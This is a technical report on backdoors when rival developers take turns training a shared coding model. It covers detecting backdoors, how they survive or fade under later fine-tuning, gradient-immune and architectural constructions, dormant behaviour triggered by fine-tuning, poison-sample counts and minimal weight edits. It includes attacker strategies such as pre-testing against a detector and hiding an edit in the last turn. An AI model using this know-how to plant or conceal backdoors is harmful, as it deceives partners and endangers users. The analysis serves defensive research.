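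A more general detector would look for something that all backdoors share. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) broke activations down into simpler features and found five that several different backdoors affected strongly. They trained a classifier on one backdoor and tried it on others in six models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. It scored a triggered prompt above a clean one 60% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This classifier, too, detects a backdoor in use, so A would need triggered prompts to learn anything about θ2.

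### A small hidden change inside a large honest one

Most of these experiments are easier than A's task, because the hidden behaviour was a large part of what the model learned. Petrowitsch and colleagues used fine-tuning data in which 20% to 50% of the examples were backdoor examples, and did not test smaller shares. B could use far fewer backdoor examples. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If B's turn used a million documents, 250 would be 0.025% of them.

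Comparing weights can miss a hidden change when B's legitimate training has stronger effects. The total change is ΔW = L + H, where L comes from B's legitimate data and H is the hidden part. If L and H use separate patterns and directions, and L contains 50 terms stronger than anything in H, a program that keeps only the 20 strongest terms of ΔW discards H completely. A can't subtract L first because it has neither B's data nor B's seed. It also can't train a matched clean control, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, because that would require B's prompts.

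Several teams have mixed the narrow training data with ordinary data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents of false facts and added increasing amounts of general web text. Even one part web text to ten parts false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also tended to learn the false facts less well, which may explain part of the fading. Kocher and colleagues' output comparison did better than the activation method at every mixture they tried, though even their most diluted mixture was one-third narrow data.

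Haselhorst and colleagues used training data in which only 10% concerned the backdoor, and about half of that contained the trigger. Their rankings were still well above chance. But the other 90% was ordinary instruction data, which probably changed an already instruction-tuned model much less than three weeks of new code would. Hughes and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 1% to 10%, but without an earlier checkpoint for comparison. None of these tests combined a very small hidden part with a large change like the one Cursor made to Kimi.

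The timing of the hidden training may matter as much as its share of the data. Minder and colleagues also compared models from before chat training with versions that had gone through chat training and then learned false facts. The agent did about as well as before, even though the difference now included a broad change as well as a narrow one. The narrow training had come last and on its own. So B may leave a readable trace if it trains honestly for three weeks and adds a backdoor in the final hour, but the trace is more likely to fade if B spreads the same examples through all three weeks. This is an inference from models that learned false facts, which affect ordinary answers more than a backdoor does.

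### What a detection rate tells a rival

To decide whether to accept θ2, A needs to know what share of backdoored models its detector flags and what share of clean models it wrongly flags. Few studies report both. Suppose A's detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored still depends on how likely A thought a backdoor was before the test. The table covers 10,000 hypothetical final turns in each of two cases, one where A trusts B almost completely and one where A thinks B is as likely to cheat as not.

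| | Prior suspicion 1% | Prior suspicion 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Clean models flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | 15.4% | 94.7% |
| Chance of a backdoor after a pass | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If A trusts B, about 85% of alarms are false, and breaking off the deal after each one would usually punish an honest partner. An alarm is then a reason to investigate further. If A is deeply suspicious, an alarm is very likely to be correct, but a joint model that passes still has almost a one-in-ten chance of containing a backdoor. A company about to run that model on its customers' code might find that risk too high.

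The two rates are uncertain. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about once in 18 tries. An alarm from such a detector would raise a 1% suspicion only to about 4%. Real audits can also go much worse than laboratory tests. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors had to pick out the two models of five that deliberately underperformed. They classified only one of the five correctly, but would have classified three correctly by calling them all normal.

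If B knows A's detector, it can run the same comparison before sending anything, since it has both θ1 and θ2. If each new version of the backdoor has an independent 10% chance of passing, B needs ten attempts on average. Once B sends only backdoored versions that pass, the detection rate against B is zero, regardless of the rate measured in the laboratory. A pass would then raise A's suspicion from, say, 50% to 51%, because an honest B that didn't test its model first would sometimes set off the alarm.

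A can make such preparation harder by keeping its test prompts and its detector's details secret until B has delivered θ2. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their method but not the defender's prompts, and found that the attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

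## What survives from earlier turns

B also faces a risk from A, because it built θ2 on A's weights and will run it on its own customers' code. A could have hidden a backdoor in θ1, and B cannot prove that θ1 is clean, just as A cannot prove that θ2 is. Unlike A, B has some protection because it trains the model for three weeks after A hands it over, and ordinary training tends to weaken planted behaviour. Persistence is the degree to which planted behaviour survives later training by others. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the attack success rate before and after that training.

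### Why ordinary training weakens a backdoor

B's data almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger for A's backdoor, so B's training neither rewards nor punishes the planted behaviour. But it still changes many of the weights the backdoor depends on, which can break the backdoor as a side effect.

Zhan and colleagues express this as a formula for one step of honest training. They define a backdoor loss L, which is low when the model is very likely to give the planted response to a triggered input. After one honest step,

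new L ≈ old L − η × (b · g)

Here g is the gradient of the ordinary loss, b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and b · g is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, if a toy model has two weights, with b = (1, −2) and g = (3, 2), then b · g = 3 − 4 = −1. With η = 0.01, the backdoor loss rises by 0.01, which slightly weakens the backdoor. If b · g were positive, honest training would strengthen the backdoor by accident.

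In all three models that Zhan and colleagues tested, b · g was negative right after the backdoor was planted. They also made variants of one backdoored model and gave each the same honest training. Afterward, the attack success rate ranged from 23% for the variants with the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for those with the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, those with a higher b · g (scaled by the size of b) generally kept more of the backdoor. But the formula describes only a single small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps, so it can't predict the result of a long run.

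The direction of the gradients also mattered in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025), which scored the similarity of the two gradients on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After clean fine-tuning, an ordinary backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70%, while one with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. These scores compare gradients at the model's final layer, whereas the one-step formula uses all the weights. The two measures can disagree, so the fall at 0.20 doesn't necessarily contradict the formula, which predicts a small gain when the similarity across all the weights is slightly positive.

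In tests by Cui and colleagues, ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. The researchers also say that backdoors survive better when developers try to preserve a model's earlier skills by mixing old examples into the new data or freezing some of the weights. B has good reason to preserve what A taught the model, since that is what it gets from the deal, but the more carefully it does so, the more of A's hidden behaviour it may keep.

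### A backdoor in a software agent

In the experiment closest to A's position, by Zhan and colleagues, a comment in the code made an agent send out a file of credentials. The attacker knew about as much about the next developer as A knows about B. The attacker knew that the developer would train the model to repair software, and knew the program that connected the model to its tools, but had no access to the developer's data.

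The developer trained the model with 3,000 supervised updates on 5,000 records of successful repairs, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. None of the repair tasks had appeared in the data used to plant the backdoor. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Model size | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
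| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered cases, so a one-point change could easily be chance. The true rate behind the 20% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Still, the rate clearly fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, and some of the backdoor clearly remained.

A low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If A placed the comment in ten files, each with an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 89%. At 7% each, it would be about 52%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, and every failure would leave the comment in a file where B might find it.

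Reinforcement learning did little to remove what was left. One possible reason is that the training tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the agent never tried the planted command and was never penalized for it. Reinforcement learning also used a hundredth of the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning and far fewer steps, so it probably changed the weights much less. Zhan and colleagues don't settle on an explanation. In a variant of the test that put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at 2%.

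An older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), fits this pattern. According to Zhan and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that made models write insecure code, and the backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The study made it widely known that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but its models did not go through a second developer's training on long software tasks.

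B may remove much more of what earlier turns left by training on fresh data than by training longer on the same data. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model 3,100 more updates on the same data, the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then continued from a checkpoint near the end of that run with 4,871 records the model had not seen, and after another 3,100 updates the rate was 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the new records came from failed repairs and the matching run on old data was shorter. The experiment also didn't establish whether the model stayed as good at its ordinary work.

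Results also varied with the choice of data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker, the developer and the final test shared some data. The backdoor rate in that version was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion one after supervised fine-tuning, and 44% and 55% after reinforcement learning. Backdoors may survive better when the later training resembles the data used to plant them, but Zhan and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

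A can also design a backdoor to survive later training. One that the researchers designed this way still worked in 76% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter model after both stages. How well this works depends on the setting. Cui and colleagues' method kept more than 99% of a backdoor's effect in their own tests, but only 52% when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to software agents. A backdoor not designed to survive kept 40% on the same data.

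Planting the backdoor damaged the model enough that B would probably notice. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the insertion and only 20 after it. B holds both θ0 and θ1 and can run the same benchmark on each, and a drop that large would end the collaboration. A more careful attacker might do less damage. The two smaller models can't be used to test this, since they solved none of the tasks even before the insertion.

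Backdoors planted during pre-training also fade. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They did this with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and the backdoor worked almost every time. They then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate declined slowly, but at a different pace for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. So even if B could watch a backdoor fade during its first week, it couldn't safely predict how strong the backdoor would be in the third.

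### A network that gradient descent cannot change

All these backdoors faded because training changed the weights they relied on. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent this completely, at least for networks that answer 0 or 1. Any such network can be rewritten as another one that gives exactly the same outputs and satisfies

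∇ℓ(w) = 0

for every loss ℓ that depends on its outputs. Here w is the list of all its weights and ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient. A training step subtracts η times the gradient, so it subtracts zero, and the weights stay the same after any number of steps.

The construction puts three copies of the original network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. The copies give the same output on any input, so the votes total either 0 or 3, and the final unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5. Changing a single weight inside a copy can flip at most one vote, which turns 0 into 1 or 3 into 2 and leaves the majority the same. Small changes to the final unit's own parameters also have no effect, since its threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 3. Because a small change to any one weight leaves the output the same, every entry of the gradient is zero.

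If A handed B a model like this, B would notice very quickly. The model would have an extra layer and be about three times the agreed size, so a two-terabyte file would become six terabytes. The loss would also stay flat from the first step of B's training, and three weeks later θ2 would be identical to θ1.

A more practical attacker would protect only the backdoor from later training. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of their signature backdoor already have this protection. The signature checker never activates on ordinary inputs, so with common types of unit its weights receive a gradient of zero and stay intact while the rest of the model learns normally. However, B could find the added checker by comparing the architecture with the one the parties agreed on. If A instead built the checker from units that also do ordinary work, B's training would change those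 units and could break the checker.

The theorem also has limits for a coding assistant. A language model computes graded scores for thousands of tokens, and a slight change in one weight usually shifts those scores a little, so the flat majority vote has no direct equivalent. The proof doesn't cover the many training programs that shrink all the weights slightly at every step, whatever the gradient is. These limits follow from how the proof works, and nobody appears to have tested the rewrite on a large language model.

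A backdoor built into a model's architecture can survive even a complete restart of training. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), the defender replaced all the weights of a backdoored image classifier with random ones and trained it on a different task. This removed backdoors stored in the weights, but one built into the architecture still reduced the model's accuracy to chance whenever the trigger was present. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports the same pattern across several studies. B should therefore write or inspect the model's code itself, because training alone will not remove such a backdoor.

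### Choosing the random starting point

Whoever begins a run can also choose the random numbers that fill the network before training starts. A and B begin from weights they both already hold, so if those weights came from a public model, its maker could have chosen the numbers. If A and B instead trained from scratch and A went first, A could choose them.

The white-box undetectable backdoors described earlier work this way. In the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, part of the persistence comes with the construction. The model computes F(x) = g(Mx), where M is the random first layer and g is everything after it. The planter's secret list z makes Mz almost zero, so adding z to an input hardly changes what the first layer passes on:

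M(x + z) = Mx + Mz ≈ Mx

The later layers then give almost the same output no matter how another party trains them, as long as the first layer stays frozen and the later layers stay within the limits in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

Suppose B also trained the first layer, which has 10,000 inputs and weights with a typical size of 1, and each entry of z is +1 or −1. If training shifted every weight by about 0.01 in directions unrelated to z, adding z would change each first-layer output by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Adding an unrelated pattern of the same size would change it by about 100. The backdoor in this example would be much less precise but would still exist. But real training doesn't move weights at random, so the result could be better or worse for the planter.

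No one has proved that a backdoor in the initial randomness survives training of the whole network. Goldwasser and colleagues name this as an open question for their random-feature constructions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements one of these constructions but does not test whether the backdoor persists, noting that a test would require more experiments but no new theory.

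Older evidence suggests that a bad starting point can affect a model throughout training, but it concerns sabotage. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes attacks that rearranged the initial weights of small image classifiers. Accuracy on handwritten digits, normally above 98%, never rose above 50%, and a user watching the training loss would have had no reason to suspect an attack. A would gain little from this kind of attack, because it also wants to use the model.

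A could also tamper with the random number generator instead of the numbers themselves. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reports such an attack on a defence that adds noise to a model's inputs. The altered generator was very hard to detect with a standard set of randomness tests at its default settings. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) presents RNGGuard, a program that enforces rules about where a machine-learning system gets its random numbers. It can protect A's computers from an intruder, but it can't reassure B, which doesn't control those computers. B would be safer if it supplied some of the randomness, for example through a joint coin-flipping protocol like the one Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

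### Behaviour that appears after the next turn

B's training could also switch on something that A had left dormant. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small language models so that they behaved normally until somebody else fine-tuned them. In one test, the altered models inserted an advertisement into 0.3% of their answers before fine-tuning and up to 65.3% after 2,000 steps on harmless data. The rate depended heavily on the data, and it stayed below 1% with one general instruction dataset. The altered models also did somewhat worse on most benchmarks than comparable clean ones.

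Unlike a backdoor, this behaviour needs no trigger in the input. Fine-tuning activates it, and it then appears in ordinary answers. B would probably discover it when testing θ2, but might well blame its own data. Since θ1 behaved properly and θ2 didn't, A could accuse B. Comparing checkpoints would support the accusation, because this method assigns each change to the turn in which it appeared. B could respond by briefly running the same training on θ0. If the behaviour developed only in the copy that started from θ1, A's turn would be the cause. Both the danger and the remedy are inferences from the experiment, which involved no rival developers.

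Dormant behaviour can also have a trigger. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers that other programs can use. Their backdoor was inactive in the released model and became active after a later developer fine-tuned it on clean images, with success rates of up to 97%. The success rates of earlier methods often fell to between 1% and 3% when the developer trained the whole model.

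The two teams disagree about how much the attacker has to know about the later training. Gloaguen and colleagues found that general data worked well and that imitating the user's dataset didn't help. Jin and colleagues found that the attacker had to anticipate the kind of task and collect similar images, and that the other team's method often failed. The difference may come from the type of model or from how much the later training changed it. A knows that B will train on code, so A can anticipate the later training better than most attackers could, but neither team tested anything like three weeks of training on a very large model.

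A might want B's data more than control over the model. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes pretrained models that have been altered to capture the data a later party trains them on. This would be especially damaging to B, which refuses to show A its private code but sends back the weights it trained on that code. The backdoor must also survive that training. The simplest guarantee that it will applies when the main body of the network stays frozen, but B would train the whole network.

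### What an earlier party has to predict

Researchers in federated learning, where a server repeatedly averages updates from many participants, encountered this problem before large language models became common. When one participant planted a backdoor, the others' updates usually erased it. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) simulated an attacker who anticipated the other participants' later updates, using its own data because it had no access to theirs. The attacker supplied 100 of about 20,000 updates, all within the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, its backdoor worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an attacker who considered only the current round.

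That system limited the size of each update but had no other defence, and Wen and colleagues report that their attack did not defeat other kinds of protection. When A and B take turns, no server averages A's update with anyone else's, so the backdoor reaches B at full strength. But B then trains the model alone, for as long as it likes, on data that A has never seen, which makes the attacker's task harder.

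B's task is much simpler because it trains last. No later training can weaken a backdoor that B plants in the final hour, and the file B tests is the same one that is deployed. A can only simulate B's turn with substitute data, and it must hand over θ1 before it learns whether the simulation was realistic. Anything A does to help its changes survive must also get past B's benchmarks and architecture check.

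B can reduce its risk further by training on fresh data, or by discarding θ1 and starting again from θ0. Starting again removes anything A hid in the weights, along with everything useful A taught the model.

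## Alternating and interleaved training

If A and B each get one turn and B goes second, B is better placed both to shape the model's visible behaviour and to hide something in it. An obvious compromise is to alternate, with A and B swapping the model every day, every hour or after every batch of data instead of handing it over once after three weeks. The last turn would then be a tiny part of the run. Under some conditions this makes the visible behaviour fairer, but it does much less to prevent hidden behaviour, which a party can build up over many small turns.

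### First and last place in a rotation

Much of the evidence on visible behaviour comes from research for hospitals, which may want a joint model but can't share patients' records. In *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning*, Madaan, Gawali and colleagues (2021) tested split learning, an early method for this in which each hospital keeps part of the network and a central server holds the rest. The hospitals train one after another, so the server's part is trained in turns, much like the model that A and B share.

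The team used 8,708 chest X-rays from three private hospitals and two public collections to train a model to recognise suspected tuberculosis. Each dataset had one turn per round, and each run lasted ten rounds. For each dataset, the team used 500 test images from the same source to compare a run in which that dataset came first in each round with one in which it came last.

The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model finds most true cases with few false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.1 because a tenth of the test images showed suspected tuberculosis.

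| Dataset | First in the round | Last in the round | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Second hospital | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Third hospital | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MIMIC (public) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Padchest (public) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The model scored higher on every dataset when that dataset came last in the training order. The second hospital, which had the most training images, gained the most. Federated learning gave the same score in either position, as expected, because its participants train in parallel. A parallel variant of split learning also showed no order effect. But in four of the five cases, training last gave a higher score than federated learning, so a party that could secure the last turn would have a reason to refuse parallel training.

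The disadvantage of going first grew as more participants joined. Madaan and colleagues followed the first hospital while adding the other datasets one at a time. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. With two participants, the hospital's kappa was 20% lower when it went first than when it went last, and with five it was 63% lower. The team doesn't report how much the scores varied between repeated runs, so chance may have affected the size of these gaps, but the effect had the same direction in all five datasets.

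A and B would pass the whole model back and forth, which is closer to serial federated learning. In *Cyclical Weight Consolidation*, Song, Wang and Wang (2024) simulated four sites that trained small image classifiers in rotation on very different data. Early in training, a site's accuracy on its own test images rose to as much as 100% after its turn, then fell very low when the next site trained. The low points rose slowly as the rotation continued.

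Longer turns didn't speed up training. When each site went through its data once per turn, the model needed 37 rounds to reach 75% accuracy on handwritten digits. With eight passes per turn, it needed 39 rounds, so it took about eight times as much training.

Song and colleagues reduced the swings by adding a penalty to each site's loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + σ × Σ Cᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ′)²

Here θᵢ′ is the value of weight i when the model arrived, Cᵢ estimates how much the earlier sites depend on that weight, and σ sets the strength of the penalty. In the most uneven test with handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy from 85.5% to 98.0%, compared with 93.6% for federated averaging. On a harder set of photographs, the strongest penalty tested removed the swings entirely but left the model with lower final accuracy than a moderate penalty did. A and B could agree to use such a penalty, but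 B runs its own training program and could leave it out.

### Shorter turns and reversed orders

*Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues, 2025, accepted for AAAI 2026) comes closer to testing turn length itself. In the paper's version of split learning, the participants train their own layers in parallel, while the server trains its layers on one participant's batch after another. The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the most uneven setting, 80% of each participant's images belonged to a single class.

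The classes the server processed last in each cycle consistently did best. In one such run, overall accuracy was 43% after 100 rounds, compared with 80% when every participant had the same mix of classes.

The team then varied how many participants with the same main class came in a row and measured the gap between the best class and the average class. For a compact network called MobileNet, the gap was 29 percentage points when the main class changed with every batch, 39 points when it changed after five batches and 43 points when it changed after ten. Shorter blocks narrowed the gap, but even the shortest left it almost three times as large as the 10 points the team measured with evenly mixed data. Some of the remaining gap may have come from the participants' own layers, which the system averages after each round.

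The benefit of short blocks also depended on the task and the network. For a larger network, ResNet101, the gap grew from 24 to 70 points as the blocks grew from one batch to ten. Block length made almost no difference for MobileNet on photographs of house numbers or on a collection with 100 classes.

Tirana and colleagues found that reversing the order each cycle, which should spread the last class's advantage around, helped only in some settings. When 60% of each participant's images came from its main class, reversal reduced MobileNet's gap by up to 12% but didn't improve accuracy. With an 80% share and blocks of ten, it made no real difference. A random order was worse than a fixed cycle for MobileNet on CIFAR-10, with a gap of 46 points.

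A method that only partly relied on taking turns did much better, cutting the gap from 43 points to 15 in the setting with blocks of ten. It trained separate copies of the network's last few layers and averaged them after each round. All the models were image classifiers trained from scratch, so a large pretrained language model might forget at a different rate.

### A toy model of alternation

A simple calculation shows how the last mover's visible advantage depends on the length of a turn. It is an original derivation, and no experiment has tested it on rival developers. Suppose that each party has one preferred set of weights and that every turn moves the model part of the way there:

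θt = a·θ(t−1) + (1 − a)·m

Here m is the preferred set of the party whose turn it is, and a is the fraction of the previous model that remains after the turn.

Gradient descent works exactly like this when the loss is a simple bowl with its lowest point at m. If the loss is ½k‖θ − m‖², where k measures how steep the bowl is, the gradient is k(θ − m). One training step then gives

new θ = θ − ηk(θ − m) = (1 − ηk)θ + ηk·m

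After n steps, a = (1 − ηk)ⁿ, so a longer turn has a smaller a.

The last turn contributes a share of 1 − a to the final weights. The turn before it contributes a(1 − a), because the last turn shrinks its effect by a factor of a, and the one before that contributes a²(1 − a). In a long alternation that ends with B, B made the last turn, the third from last, the fifth from last and so on:

B's share = (1 − a)(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + a)

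If a is the fraction of the previous model that remains after each turn, A's share is a/(1 + a). When a = 0.5, A gets 33% and B gets 67%. When a = 0.9, A gets 47% and B gets 53%. The table shows what happens if each step moves the model a thousandth of the way to the current party's preferred weights.

| Steps per turn | Fraction surviving a turn (a) | Last mover's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 99.3% |
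| 1,000 | 0.368 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 0.905 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 50.03% |

In this model, very short turns almost remove the last mover's visible advantage, but they require far more handovers. A two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, so a thousand handovers would take more than 18 days.

With only a few turns, the parties can split influence more evenly by choosing an order other than strict alternation. For four turns with a = 0.9, the turns count for 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 relative to the last. The shares below exclude the remaining influence of the starting weights. In the order ABAB, B's share is (0.81 + 1)/3.439, or 52.6%. In the order BAAB, B still moves last, but its other turn now counts least, so its share falls to (0.729 + 1)/3.439, or 50.3%.

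This works only if the last turn doesn't outweigh everything before it. Relative to the last turn, all the earlier turns together count for less than

a + a² + a³ + … = a/(1 − a)

If a is below 0.5, this sum is below 1, so no order can balance the shares. With a = 0.4, for example, B would get more than 60% of the joint contribution even if A had taken every earlier turn. The parties would have to shorten the last turn instead.

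The model predicts that going first is worse with five participants than with two, because more turns come afterwards, and this agrees with Madaan and colleagues' results. But it overstates the benefit of reversing the order. With two parties and a = 0.5, it predicts that reversing the order every cycle would cut the last mover's share from 67% to 60%, a much larger relative improvement than Tirana and colleagues measured. Unlike the model, real networks don't move in a straight line towards a fixed target, and training on one party's data can also improve skills that the other party wants. The model also assumes that each turn overwrites everything the network has learned at the same rate, which is a poor assumption for a backdoor.

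### Why a backdoor doesn't average out

When A and B both want the assistant to recommend their own libraries, they compete over the same answers. Each turn by A undoes some of what B did, and the result is a compromise. If B plants a backdoor instead, A's training doesn't compete with it, because A's data almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger.

A formula by Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, helps to explain this. They calculate the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a desired change in the network's output. Suppose an input reaches the layer as a list of numbers z, and the layer's result has to change by d. The smallest weight change that does this is

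ΔW = d·zᵀ / ‖z‖²

If a different input reaches the layer as y, the layer's output for that input changes by d × (z·y)/‖z‖². When y and z are orthogonal, z·y is zero and the output does not change.

The same reasoning applies to A's training, although this is an inference from the formula. If A trains on y, the gradient for the layer is e·yᵀ, where e describes the error. When z·y is zero, this gradient has no component in the direction of ΔW, so A's training step neither strengthens nor weakens B's change. In a real network, the patterns overlap somewhat and training also changes other layers, so the backdoor can still fade.

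A hidden change can build up even when turns are short. Suppose each of B's turns adds δ to the change, and each of A's turns preserves a fraction r of the total. Over many turns, the total approaches δ/(1 − r), which is 20 times what B adds in one turn if r = 0.95. Shortening the turns makes δ smaller, but it also brings r closer to 1 because A has less time to erode the change. If δ and 1 − r both shrink in proportion to turn length, the total still approaches the same limit.

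One experiment by Souly and colleagues resembles interleaved training, although only one team trained the model. To plant an English-to-German backdoor, they inserted poisoned batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and used clean batches at the other steps. When the poisoned batches had the same make-up, the backdoor needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples in each case, so the clean batches made little difference. If A and B alternated batch by batch, A's training would probably have a similarly small effect on a backdoor in B's batches, at least while B kept adding poisoned examples.

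In another test, the team used batches that contained only poisoned examples. About four of them produced a strong backdoor, whether the model had trained on 35,000 batches of clean data or 142,000. The amount of clean training before the last turn therefore gave little protection. A limit of one batch per turn might stop B from inserting a backdoor in a single turn, but B would have many turns to try.

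### How much data a backdoor needs

A and B might agree to limit how much unusual data either may use, but the number of poisoned examples seems to matter much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

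A more complicated behaviour can need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, which are requests to outside programs. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Too little ordinary data also made the behaviour appear without its trigger, which made the model easy to catch.

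This higher minimum is still low for rivals who exchange a model hundreds of times, since 1,000 examples spread over 100 turns is ten per turn. The two results also suggest that A can't rely on a single safe number, because the minimum varies with the behaviour and A doesn't know what B might want to hide.

The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, also matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo at several learning rates. About 20 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate, but it took about 90 at one 16 times lower. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with all the poisoned data at the end of the run. This worked very well with 100 or more poisoned examples at a constant learning rate, but was much less successful when the learning rate fell steadily during the run.

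A final phase with very small steps might therefore make the last turn less dangerous. But B sets its own learning rate, unlike an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's data. B could promise small steps and take large ones, so A would need some way to limit the effect of B's turn.

### How few weights a backdoor needs

B doesn't have to train the shared model to change it. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors? (2026)*, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote changes directly into the weights of other models, without using training data, calculating gradients or running the models it was editing. In one set of tests, three such edits changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the weights, and the planted behaviour then appeared on every test input that contained the trigger. Conventional poisoned training changed at least 96% of the weights in the same comparison.

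Two of the edits were made after honest fine-tuning, much as an edit in the final hour of B's turn would be. They lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The drop was larger in ResNet-18, an image classifier. In one case changing six weights was enough, but the paper doesn't claim that six would be enough for other triggers or starting models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also describes deliberately concentrated changes. Its method limits the effect on ordinary accuracy by altering only a few columns in each weight matrix, each of which controls a single unit.

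*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that changing a single bit, the smallest possible edit, can plant a backdoor in a model that stores its weights at full precision. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) also cites this result. The attack alters the model in a computer's memory while the model is running, so whoever controls that computer could make a change even after the last training turn, and comparing saved checkpoints would not reveal it.

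Flipping one bit can change a weight greatly, however. In the standard 32-bit number format, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A check for unusually large weights would catch that immediately, but flipping one of the number's least significant bits would have almost no effect.

The number of changed weights is useful evidence to A only if B was supposed to leave most of them unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so a few thousand extra edits would not affect the count.

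### Caps on the size of each turn

The parties could limit the total size of a turn's change instead. The usual measure is

‖Δθ‖ = √(Σ(Δθᵢ)²)

where Δθᵢ is the change in weight i. A has both θ1 and θ2, so it can calculate this exactly and reject θ2 if the result is above the agreed cap. In federated learning, a server can enforce a cap by shrinking any update that exceeds it. *MARS* (2025), which proposes a different defence, explains that such caps rest on the assumption that updates containing a backdoor are much larger than honest ones.

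For any given input, a low enough cap does provide a guarantee. Let γ be the margin, meaning how far the score of the model's top answer exceeds that of the runner-up, and let L measure how strongly the scores can respond to changes in the weights. Evans and Tanner prove that the top answer can change only if

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ/(√2·L)

They tried this on one image and a ResNet-18 classifier. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so no weight change smaller than about 0.0032 could alter the answer. They then pruned the network, setting more and more of its weights to zero. The answer changed only when the total weight change was between 0.073 and 0.091, more than 20 times the guaranteed limit. An attacker who chose the weight changes deliberately might alter the answer with a much smaller total change.

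A would struggle to turn this guarantee into a useful cap. A doesn't know which inputs contain B's trigger, so it can't calculate their margins. Coding assistants also often have several good candidates for the next token, so some margins are close to zero. Any cap low enough to keep every answer the same would also block B's legitimate training, which is supposed to change the model's answers.

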